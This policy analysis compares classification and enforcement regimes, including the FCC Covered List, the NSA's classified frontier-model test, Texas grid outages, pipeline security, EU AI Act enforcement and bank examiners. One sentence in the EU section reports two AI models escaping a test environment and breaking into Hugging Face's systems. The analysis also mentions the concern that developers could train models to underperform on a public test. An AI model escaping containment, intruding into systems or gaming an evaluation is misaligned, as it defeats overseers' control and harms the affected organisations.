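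In 2022 the FCC defined critical infrastructure very broadly. It combined a general statutory definition with a list of 16 economic sectors, including food and agriculture, and a list of 55 national functions, and it included systems connected with any of them. Hikvision and Dahua challenged both the listing of their equipment and the definition. In *Hikvision USA v. FCC* (April 2024), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the listing. The companies argued that cameras were not the kind of communications equipment the 2020 law covered, but the court held that Congress had endorsed the existing list when it passed the 2021 law. The court found the definition too broad, because not everything connected with farming or the water supply is critical and the FCC had not justified including it all. It sent the definition back for the agency to redo.

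The binding label thus settled which companies were dangerous but not how far the duty reached. Once the listing was beyond argument, the scope of the ban was what remained to fight over in court. (Whose reading of a shared rule courts accept became a harder question two months later, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous laws.)

In most split regimes, a product stays unclassified if the classifier does nothing. In December 2024 Congress used the same list to reverse this default for DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, and its smaller rival Autel. A national security agency had one year to determine whether their equipment posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency finished in time, the FCC had to add the equipment to the list anyway.

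Such a default closes the gap that delay would leave and gives the firm a reason to cooperate with a review. It also lets an agency ban a product by doing nothing, without evidence or reasons that a court could examine. DJI saw this danger and asked the agencies to begin the review. On 22 December 2025, just before the deadline, the FCC listed the DJI and Autel equipment named in the law. It went much further than the default required by also listing all new foreign-made drones and their critical components, based on a determination by an interagency body that the White House had convened. The following month the FCC exempted some drones until the end of 2026, including models that the Pentagon had already cleared.

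### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The covered-frontier-model label in the White House order of June 2026 is at the other end of the scale. Section 3 of the order is short, and much depends on its wording.

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold for the label. It says "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. Literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, but the usual interpretation is broader. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the director as deciding which systems meet the threshold, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based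 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the director as both setting and applying the standard. The broader interpretation is probably right because the order names nobody else who could apply the threshold.

The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result. It also cannot avoid being assessed. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who points out that developers can decline the program but not the label.

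Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the test, give the government 30 days of access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get access next. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no waiting period between their access and a public release.

Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models, so officials cannot cite section 3 as their authority for one. They keep any powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue simply because officials had breached section 3(c).

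The administration had little choice about making the framework voluntary. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, it could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But the administration chose to keep the scheme light. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days instead of 30, and President Trump called off the signing because he feared losing the American lead over China. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

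### Secrecy, speed and accountability

The case for classifying the test is that, if the NSA published its tasks, foreign hackers could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect, and developers could train their models to do badly on the test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts the point about hackers but criticises the rest of the scheme. Some safety researchers welcomed the approach, including Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In the reactions that IAPS collected, she called the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying covered models important steps towards managing the risks systematically.

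Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made the case for speed at a security conference in August. He said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He wanted a flexible structure in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly. The 48 hours are an exaggeration, but older regimes have moved slowly. The grid regulators took more than three years to turn a field test into a new threshold, and the MetLife case lasted three years from the lawsuit to the end of the appeal. By contrast, new AI models with strong hacking skills appeared every few weeks in the summer of 2026.

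The critics mostly object to the lack of any check on the NSA. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually review the records. The order compares just as badly with the two older regimes for designating firms.

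| | Stability council | FCC Covered List | Covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | Two-thirds of a council of regulators | Security agencies, other executive bodies or Congress | The NSA director |
| What follows | Federal Reserve supervision | No new equipment approvals and no federal subsidy | No legal duty |
| What the public can see | The criteria and a public explanation of each decision | The list, but not always the evidence | Neither the threshold nor the results |
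| How a firm can object | A hearing, then court | Court, against the FCC's order | No procedure in the order |

A label that imposes no duties may need as many safeguards as one that does, even though the firm has less to lose, because American courts generally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences. A developer that thought the NSA had mislabelled its model might be unable to challenge the label in court, even if customers or other agencies treated it as a warning. MetLife could expose the flaws in the Council's reasoning in court only because its designation had legal effect.

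A possible compromise is to keep the test secret but have someone check it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The same proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor takes time, which is a problem if the government has a model for at most 30 days. But the assessor could check the benchmark in advance, which would catch errors that affect every model.

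Public testing may be shrinking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's AI testing centre, had evaluated models before release under voluntary agreements. In a June letter, Senator Budd raised reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Hickok treats the reports as confirmation that secrecy will spread beyond the classified test.

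### What the government has done since August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Although the order classifies only the benchmarking, an official would not describe the framework's contents, explaining, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The risk of helping hackers does not explain this decision, because rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of partners reveal nothing about which attacks the NSA can detect.

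Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, and only participants were to see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. A smaller developer can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know the threshold or the terms on which the government will handle its model.

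The White House also told developers on 4 August that the programme would leave out open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify. Cairncross called American open-source AI "vital" the same day. The exclusion makes sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants the world to adopt American open models, but it is hard to defend on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once people have copied them, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict access if it turns out to be dangerous.

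The programme's status was still unclear by late August. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not name the developers or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, alleging among other things that the secrecy could hide corruption, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office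 of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Hickok feared in June that nobody could use freedom-of-information requests at all. That was slightly too pessimistic, but requesters still don't have the most important documents.

The main dispute now is whether the scheme is still voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light" to a broad launch. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies now comply out of fear, after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models two weeks earlier.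 The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the same events.

These events came before the framework was finished, so they show how officials and companies behaved rather than what the framework requires. The delay to GPT-5.6 was also only about 12 days. Just Security was probably right that judges would block a formal licence without a statute. But when a company complies with an informal request, there is no order for a court to review, so judges offer little protection against informal licensing.

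The administration has continued to rely on voluntary measures. On 29 September it unveiled another executive order and an industry accord, both on "super intelligence", and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In mid-October Conner also could not tell whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer directly affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on voluntary early access.

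## Getting a classification to a body that can act on it

Even a legally binding classification can go unenforced if the enforcer lacks the knowledge, power or staff to act on it. Each of these failures is well documented in American infrastructure. In the storm of February 2021, Texas utilities did not know which gas facilities to protect from power cuts. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not make states check the cybersecurity of water systems. The federal office in charge of pipeline security at one point had only one employee.

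### The gas facilities missing from the list

When power stations cannot meet demand, grid operators cut off some customers, because the whole grid could otherwise collapse. In Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) decides how much demand to cut, and local utilities choose which circuits to switch off. They spare circuits that serve "critical loads", such as hospitals and police stations. A utility can do this only if it knows which of its customers are critical.

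*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) presents an investigation by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the grid's standards body, into what happened when an arctic front reached Texas. Investigators collected data from grid operators, power station owners and a sample of gas producers, processors and pipelines. Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states broke down, lost output or failed to start a total of 4,124 times. ERCOT ordered power cuts that peaked at 20,000 megawatts and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

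About half of Texas's power stations by output burn gas, and gas wells and processing plants need electricity. The cuts therefore fed on themselves:

1. Cold froze gas wells and power stations, so the supply of electricity fell.
2. ERCOT ordered the utilities to cut demand.
3. The utilities switched off circuits that served gas facilities, because most of these facilities were not on their lists of critical loads.
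4. The facilities stopped working, so less gas reached the power stations.
5. Those stations generated less, which made it harder for ERCOT to end the cuts.

Most of the gas production and processing facilities that the investigators surveyed had no critical status, probably partly because the application form excluded "field services". A company that ran gas wells could conclude that it need not apply, however important its wells were. ERCOT had not foreseen the problem because it doesn't disconnect circuits itself. A utility in a neighbouring region admitted that its cuts had affected some wells, but it had heard no complaints. Two other utilities in that region contacted gas companies during the storm, and either spared the companies' circuits or checked that they had generators on site.

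The missing registrations were not the main cause of the disaster. Of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel, 60% had done so by 14 February, before the first deliberate power cut, so the cuts can have started the trouble at no more than 40%. Freezing and other weather problems caused 58% of the fall in gas production. Loss of electricity caused 23.5%, including losses from power lines that the storm brought down. Fuel supply problems caused 27.3% of the failures at generating units, while frozen equipment at the power stations themselves caused 44.2%. Multiplying 23.5% by 27.3% suggests that gas facilities without electricity account for roughly 6% of those failures, and deliberate cuts for only part of that. The estimate is crude, since it covers neighbouring states too and assumes that every lost unit of gas did equal harm.

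The gap was still worth closing, because it made the shortage worse when the grid had no spare power, and registering a gas plant costs far less than protecting it against ice. Federal investigators had identified the problem after a cold spell in 2011, when they named deliberate power cuts as one of three principal causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads. But the utilities' lists in 2021 still left out most gas facilities.

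### How Texas nearly let gas companies opt out

The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, had revised the form by March 2021 to cover gas production, processing, storage and transport. In June the state passed Senate Bill 3, which created a committee to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. The bill also required the Railroad Commission and the electricity regulator to write rules together for designating critical gas facilities. Gas facilities on the map that directly serve power stations must prepare for extreme weather and accept inspections.

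The law also limited critical status to facilities prepared to operate in a weather emergency. This makes sense for a utility, because sparing a well that will freeze anyway achieves little, and every protected circuit leaves fewer to switch off. During the storm, the utilities also had to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic emergency cuts. They had so few circuits left that they struggled to rotate the outages among customers, and some homes went without power for up to four days.

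But the condition created a loophole. If a facility counts as critical only once it is prepared, and only critical facilities have to prepare, a company can avoid both the designation and the duty by doing nothing. The Railroad Commission's draft rule of autumn 2021 came close to allowing this, since an operator could leave the critical class by filing a form and paying $150. State senators objected. The final rule, adopted that November, required operators seeking an exception to provide evidence and barred exceptions for any facility on the supply-chain map. A regulator can avoid the problem by classifying a firm according to the harm its failure would cause, regardless of what the firm has done to prevent it.

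Even a complete list would not have been enough if its information came only from the firms. About 82% of the power station owners that had declared their winter preparations to ERCOT had at least one unit that failed or lost output because of freezing. ERCOT required winter plans but set no minimum content for them and no deadline for finishing the work.

### The water memorandum and its missing legal footing

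In the United States, the EPA sets drinking water rules and state agencies enforce them almost everywhere, partly through sanitary surveys, which are inspections of a water system's equipment and operation every three to five years. In a memorandum on 3 March 2023, the EPA told the states that these surveys, or an equivalent process, had to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology, meaning the computers that control pumps, valves and chemical dosing. The EPA presented the requirement as an interpretation of existing regulations.

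Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy* (2023), they argued that the EPA had imposed a new duty while avoiding the procedure for making new rules. An American agency can normally bind others only with a power that Congress has given it, and it has to invite public comment before it adopts a new regulation. An interpretive memorandum doesn't require public comment because it is only supposed to explain what a rule already means. The EPA could argue that its memorandum qualified, because the regulations define a sanitary survey as a review of a system's equipment and operation, among other things, and a computer that runs a pump is arguably part of both.

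The states replied that Congress had already dealt with the subject. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including cyber risks. Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023) sets out the states' case that the EPA could not use a memorandum to extend such duties to smaller systems. Two water associations joined the suit and argued that Congress had wanted to help small utilities with cybersecurity instead of regulating them, because the utilities could not afford the requirements.

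A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, attributed the withdrawal to the litigation and encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily. The outcome does not prove the states right, because the judges never ruled on whether the EPA had the power it claimed, but the EPA's later review of its own powers is stronger evidence for their position. Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the EPA found significant limitations in its authority under the drinking water and clean water laws. No law required wastewater systems or small drinking water systems to assess their cyber risks. The EPA proposed legislation in 2025, but the measures were still voluntary in May 2026.

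Legal authority alone would not have made the scheme work, because state inspectors had little training in cybersecurity, as the states told the court. Sanitary surveys, which take place every three to five years, are also a slow way to catch a threat that changes monthly. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, argued that the surveys "are not the right tool for the job" (AWWA 2023). The utilities had an interest in lighter rules, but the objection has merit. In November 2023, a few weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran broke into control equipment at a Pennsylvania water system by exploiting weak password security. An inspector with a short checklist could have spotted the weakness, but only if the survey had fallen in the right months.

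Voluntary measures have had limited reach. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers water systems a free weekly scan for security weaknesses. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) reports that enrolment rose from 130 systems to 181 between December 2022 and September 2023, out of nearly 170,000 in the sector. The government also knows little about how many attacks occur, and its planned reporting rules would exempt almost 80% of systems. The budget request for 2027 would cut CISA's outreach to infrastructure owners by about 65%.

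### Pipeline security before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for the security of American pipelines. It had the legal power that the EPA lacked. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security* explains that a 2001 law allowed the TSA to issue regulations, and that a 2007 law required it to issue them for pipelines, with inspections and enforcement, if it judged regulations appropriate. The TSA instead relied on voluntary guidelines, which the industry considered sufficient.

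In December 2018 GAO published an audit of the programme. The TSA had ranked the 100 most critical pipeline systems by volume but left operators to identify the critical facilities within each system. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 had identified none. The auditors blamed the guidelines for not clearly defining a critical facility, though the operators' motives are as unclear as those of the grid companies in 2008. The TSA's inspections of critical facilities depended on the operators' lists, so it had no such facilities to inspect in systems where operators had identified none.

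The TSA was also short of people. Its pipeline branch had shrunk from 14 positions early in the decade to one in 2014. BloombergQuint's *Watchdog Finds Significant Weakness in U.S. Pipeline Security* reports that the number of security reviews varied from about 180 a year to fewer than 40. More than 3,000 companies operate American pipelines, so at 40 reviews a year the branch would have needed at least 75 years to visit each company once, and more than two years to cover the top 100 systems alone. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) found that the TSA and the pipeline safety regulator had not reviewed their 2006 agreement on who does what in light of later developments in pipeline security.

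On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, discovered ransomware on its business computers and shut down the whole pipeline as a precaution. The hackers had got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password. Colonial restarted the pipeline five days later, after petrol stations across the Southeast had run out of fuel. Members of Congress complained that the company had put off voluntary security reviews by the TSA. Its chief executive answered that the pandemic and an office move had delayed them.

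The TSA's pipeline staff had reportedly grown to 34 positions by then, so the shortage of people was already easing, but after the attack the TSA became more willing to use its powers. On 28 May it ordered the operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a security coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their practices with the guidelines within 30 days. In July it also required specific technical protections. The TSA notified operators that their systems were critical, and the orders applied to every operator it notified, so a company could no longer avoid them by leaving its own list empty.

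The TSA issued its first order in three weeks, while the EPA's attempt to act quickly ended in court. One reason is that the 2001 law expressly lets the TSA issue emergency security directives without public comment. The EPA had no comparable power and tried to create one by interpretation. The TSA's speed caused problems, though. Operators complained that the July directive required technical measures that did not suit pipeline equipment, and a year later the TSA rewrote it to specify results and let each company choose its methods. The TSA has since had to keep renewing the directives, and it proposed a permanent regulation only in November 2024.

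### Would a European authority know?

In the EU, as in Texas, regulators rely heavily on firms to list themselves. The AI Act requires providers of most listed high-risk systems to register them in an EU database. A developer that wrongly concludes that its system is not high-risk may never appear in the database as a high-risk provider, much as a gas producer could read "field services" on the Texas form and not submit it. Market surveillance authorities would then have to find the system through complaints, press reports or their own inspections.

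National authorities also need to be able to reach one another. Each member state has to name a single point of contact so that other countries' authorities and the public know where to send a case. Marcelin found that the Commission's list had only eight states in March 2026, so an authority that discovered a dangerous system from a company elsewhere in the EU might have had no official address to write to.

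The Commission was also poorly informed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Act already obliged providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August. It has now opened three reporting channels: a complaints form for the public, another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

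### Does it have the power?

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but a national authority needs a national decision, and usually a national law, before it can order a company to do anything. As of 17 June 2026, the country-by-country record kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, showed that nine states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, one to police the market and one to approve the bodies that certify products. Another 12 had named one of the two, announced a choice or drafted a law. Six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither.

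The March and June figures measure different things, so the rise from eight to nine is weak evidence of the pace of progress. The nine states that were ready have about a fifth of the EU's population. Of the five most populous member states, only Italy had designated both. Germany's law was still before parliament, France and Spain had drafts, and Poland's bill had passed the lower house six days earlier.

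All 27 EU member states had identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, which may request documents about high-risk systems. These bodies already existed, so identifying them took little more than listing them. They cannot replace a market surveillance authority, because their right to request documents does not include the power to take a product off the market.

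### Does it have the staff?

The AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff, money and equipment but does not say how much is adequate. Ireland has spread the work among 15 existing bodies, while Cyprus has given it to its communications commissioner. Ireland's model uses inspectors who already know their industries, but each body then needs some AI expertise of its own. A scientific panel of independent experts can advise national authorities on request but can't carry out inspections for them.

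Stan reported in July that the Commission's unit for evaluating general-purpose models had 36 staff, which is still the latest known figure. The AI Office as a whole is larger. If two people worked on each model, the unit could handle 18 at a time, but tens of models are likely to exceed the 10²⁵ threshold. The unit can choose the most dangerous ones, as the TSA did with its top 100 pipelines, but then nobody examines the others closely.

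The Digital Omnibus widened the AI Office's remit. This is sensible where no national authority is ready, and it lets the same experts examine a company's model and the products built on it. It also moves work from states that lack authorities to an office with few evaluators, so it fills a gap in enforcement power but increases the workload of the office's staff.

### What the delay buys

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. Other parts of the Act already apply.

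| Rules | Apply from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | National authorities |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | AI Office |
| Labelling of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | National authorities |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | December 2026 | National authorities |
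| High-risk duties for listed uses | December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2028 | National authorities |

Defenders of the delay point out that the technical standards were not ready. The Act's high-risk duties are general. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must manage risks throughout its life. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are turning these duties into requirements that engineers can test, but they missed their original deadline in 2025. A company that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply. Without them, companies and inspectors would have to guess what "appropriate" means. Small firms would suffer most, because they can't afford lawyers to defend their guesses.

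The TSA's pipeline directives support this argument, because the agency wrote detailed technical requirements in a hurry and had to replace them within a year. An authority that enforces a rule before anyone knows how to comply with it may spend its first years arguing about the rule instead of improving safety.

However, unfinished standards cannot explain why some states still lack authorities. A government doesn't need a finished accuracy standard to decide which body will supervise AI, and the August 2025 deadline for doing so did not depend on one. The bans and labelling duties already apply, so a company in a state without a market surveillance authority can break them with little risk of a national fine, and the postponement does not help the people harmed.

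The delay also has a lasting downside, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Developers therefore have another 16 months to put recruitment and credit-scoring systems on the market under the exemption, and some may hurry to do so. Systems that public authorities use must eventually comply, but a private employer could keep using an exempt program for years.

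The Commission originally proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates that now apply. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies and authorities can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will begin on schedule even if the standards are late again. Extra time also helps only if governments use it. Power station owners in Texas had ten years after the 2011 investigation to protect their equipment against cold, and many did not. Member states must next report on their authorities' staff and budgets in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply, which leaves little time to hire if the reports show a shortage.

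## Getting several enforcers to apply one classification alike

Enforcers that know about a risk and have the power and staff to act can still treat the same firm differently. How often this happens is hard to measure, because two authorities rarely supervise the same firms. If one country fines more AI companies than its neighbour, its officials may be stricter or its companies may behave worse. American banking is an exception, because two sets of officials took turns examining the same firms under the same rules.

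### The same banks under two sets of examiners

American examiners grade every bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). The overall grade draws on six component grades, for capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank with a bad grade pays more for deposit insurance and may not get permission to merge or open branches. A bank with a state licence answers to both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

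A simple comparison of state and federal grades would mislead, because banks choose their licence and a weak bank may pick the regulator it expects to be lenient. A 1994 law happened to solve this problem by letting state and federal examiners alternate, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The law was meant to spare healthy banks from two examinations in the same year, but it also made the choice of examiner depend on the schedule rather than on the bank's finances.

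Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the grades from about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 such banks between 1996 and 2010. Their main calculation amounts to this:

*grade = the bank's usual grade + national conditions in that quarter + F (if the examiner is federal) + chance*

The first term removes whatever is specific to the bank and the second removes events such as recessions, so F measures the effect of the examiner. F was 0.095, which means that federal examiners gave worse grades. Controlling for each bank's profits, size and capital lowered F only to 0.081, as one would expect if the bank's condition had little to do with which examiner came.

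A difference of a tenth of a grade is larger than it sounds, because nearly all these banks had a 1 or a 2 and grades usually moved one step at a time. It is roughly what would result if federal examiners gave a grade one step worse in one examination out of ten. Federal examiners made 3,665 of the 5,946 downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as almost twice as likely to downgrade, but the counts give a ratio of about 1.6 overall and 2.2 for downgrades to 3 or worse. The gap was widest for management, which leaves the most to the examiner's judgement, and narrowest for liquidity.

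Under federal examiners, the banks held slightly more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns, although their lending grew at the same pace. Some adjusted their books in the two quarters before a federal visit, so the true gap between examiners may be larger than the measured one.

The evidence suggests that state examiners were too lenient, though it doesn't rule out that federal examiners were too harsh. The gap between state and federal grades was about 40% wider in states where the rate of bank failures was one standard deviation higher. A bank whose own gap was one standard deviation larger was also 40% more likely to receive a grade of 4 or 5 later. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, and their conclusion became more cautious over time. The 2013 manuscript of *Inconsistent Regulators* concluded that inconsistency harms the effectiveness of regulation,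 while the version published in 2014 concluded that it "may" do so.

The researchers tested three explanations for the states' leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy.** The gap widened by about half when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. A state official who downgrades a struggling bank may cost the state jobs and loans, and has more reason to hesitate in a recession.
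- **Lack of skill.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, graded more like the federal agencies. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.
- **Corruption.** States with more corruption convictions were no more lenient. Nor were states whose examiners often left for jobs in finance, which were in fact tougher.

The third result is a little harder to interpret than it looks, because states were also gentler with larger banks. Those banks pay them higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand, and any of these could explain the gentler treatment.

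State regulators objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System. These objections matter because bank grades are confidential and few outsiders can repeat the analysis. But the objections don't explain why the gap would track local unemployment.

The state and federal examiners had the same rules and scale but graded differently because they had different incentives and training. A clearer rulebook from the classifying agency would leave both causes in place. Merging the enforcers would not remove every difference either. A later study by Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found that a bank's grade also depends on which examiner it gets.

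### Grading a loan once

Banks often fund a large loan together. If eight banks share one, examiners could review the same borrower eight times and reach different conclusions. Since 1977 the federal banking agencies have avoided this through the Shared National Credit Program. It now covers loans of at least $100 million shared by three or more supervised institutions, according to the *Shared National Credit Report* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The latest review covered 6,857 borrowers with commitments of $6.9 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Credit Risk for Big Bank Loans Still Moderate, US Regulators Say* (2026).

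An audit by the FDIC's inspector general, FDIC OIG's *FDIC's Participation in the Shared National Credit Program* (2007), describes how the programme worked when the minimum loan was $20 million:

1. In December the agencies wrote to the "agent" banks, which arrange shared loans and administer them for the other lenders, and asked for data by the end of January.
2. The agencies pooled the data and chose a sample, concentrating on riskier borrowers and industries. In 2007 they picked 2,098 of 7,695 loans, worth about a third of the total.
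3. A team from several agencies reviewed each sampled loan at the agent bank and gave it one grade.
4. Each agency reported the grade to the banks that it supervised.
5. Examiners who later visited any of the lenders used that grade, and reopened the question only if something significant had changed.

A lender that disagrees can appeal only to a single panel. In 2018 two banks argued that the collateral behind a loan justified a better grade than "substandard". Three senior examiners from different agencies upheld the grade, according to the OCC, and their decision settled the grade for every lender.

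The programme works because each loan is a single identifiable object, with one contract and one borrower. The agent bank holds a complete file, so all the examiners can work from the same evidence. The agencies use the same grades with the same meanings, and they agreed in advance on who leads each review and when a grade goes out of date. State and federal examiners differed most in their overall judgement of a bank's management, which meets few of these conditions.

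A shared grade makes enforcers more consistent but not more accurate. Suppose an examiner grades a loan correctly 80% of the time. If eight examiners worked separately and their errors were independent, all eight would be right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so lenders would usually hold the same loan at different grades. With one shared grade, all eight grades always match, but they are all wrong 20% of the time. On average, 6.4 of the eight grades are correct either way. Sharing the grade saves the agencies seven reviews, and they could use some of that time to improve the remaining one.

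The evidence for the programme is also weaker than its long life suggests. The auditors visited three sites and found that examiners had followed the guidance and documented their grades, but they did not test whether the grades predicted losses or whether banks were treated more consistently than before. They also found that the December letter went only to agent banks that the agencies supervised. The programme was therefore likely to miss loans that an insurance company or securities firm had arranged, and nobody knew how many of these there were.

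### Dozens of definitions of a cyber incident

Cybersecurity regulation in the United States shows how agencies' rules diverge without a common object or common grades. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security reported that 22 federal agencies had 45 rules in force requiring firms to report cyber incidents, and that it expected seven more, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). The agencies had defined reportable incidents and set deadlines for their own purposes.

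| Rule | What a firm must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Grid security standard | Compromise or disruption of protected grid systems | One hour after the firm determines that it happened |
| Federal banking agencies | A computer incident that seriously disrupts a bank's services, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | An incident that is material to investors in a listed company | Four business days after the company decides that it is material |
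| Health privacy rules | A breach of unprotected patient data that affects at least 500 people | 60 days after discovery |
| Pending rule for critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the firm reasonably believes it happened, or 24 hours after paying |

When a deadline starts matters as much as how many hours it allows. Suppose a bank has good reason on Monday at 9 a.m. to believe that hackers are in its systems, but doesn't determine until Friday at 9 a.m. that they will seriously disrupt its services. A 72-hour deadline that starts with the belief expires on Thursday morning. A 36-hour deadline that starts with the determination expires on Saturday evening, even though it is half as long.

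One attack can trigger several of these rules. A utility, for example, can owe reports on a single incident to several federal agencies (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*, 2026). Ampyx is a consultancy that sells compliance help, but a September 2026 GAO report collected similar objections from three infrastructure sectors (Geller, *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, 2026).

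Homeland Security proposed a model definition of a reportable incident that agencies could adapt to their own sectors, according to HealthITSecurity. Thirty-three departments and agencies contributed to its report (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*), but this didn't oblige any of them to change a rule.

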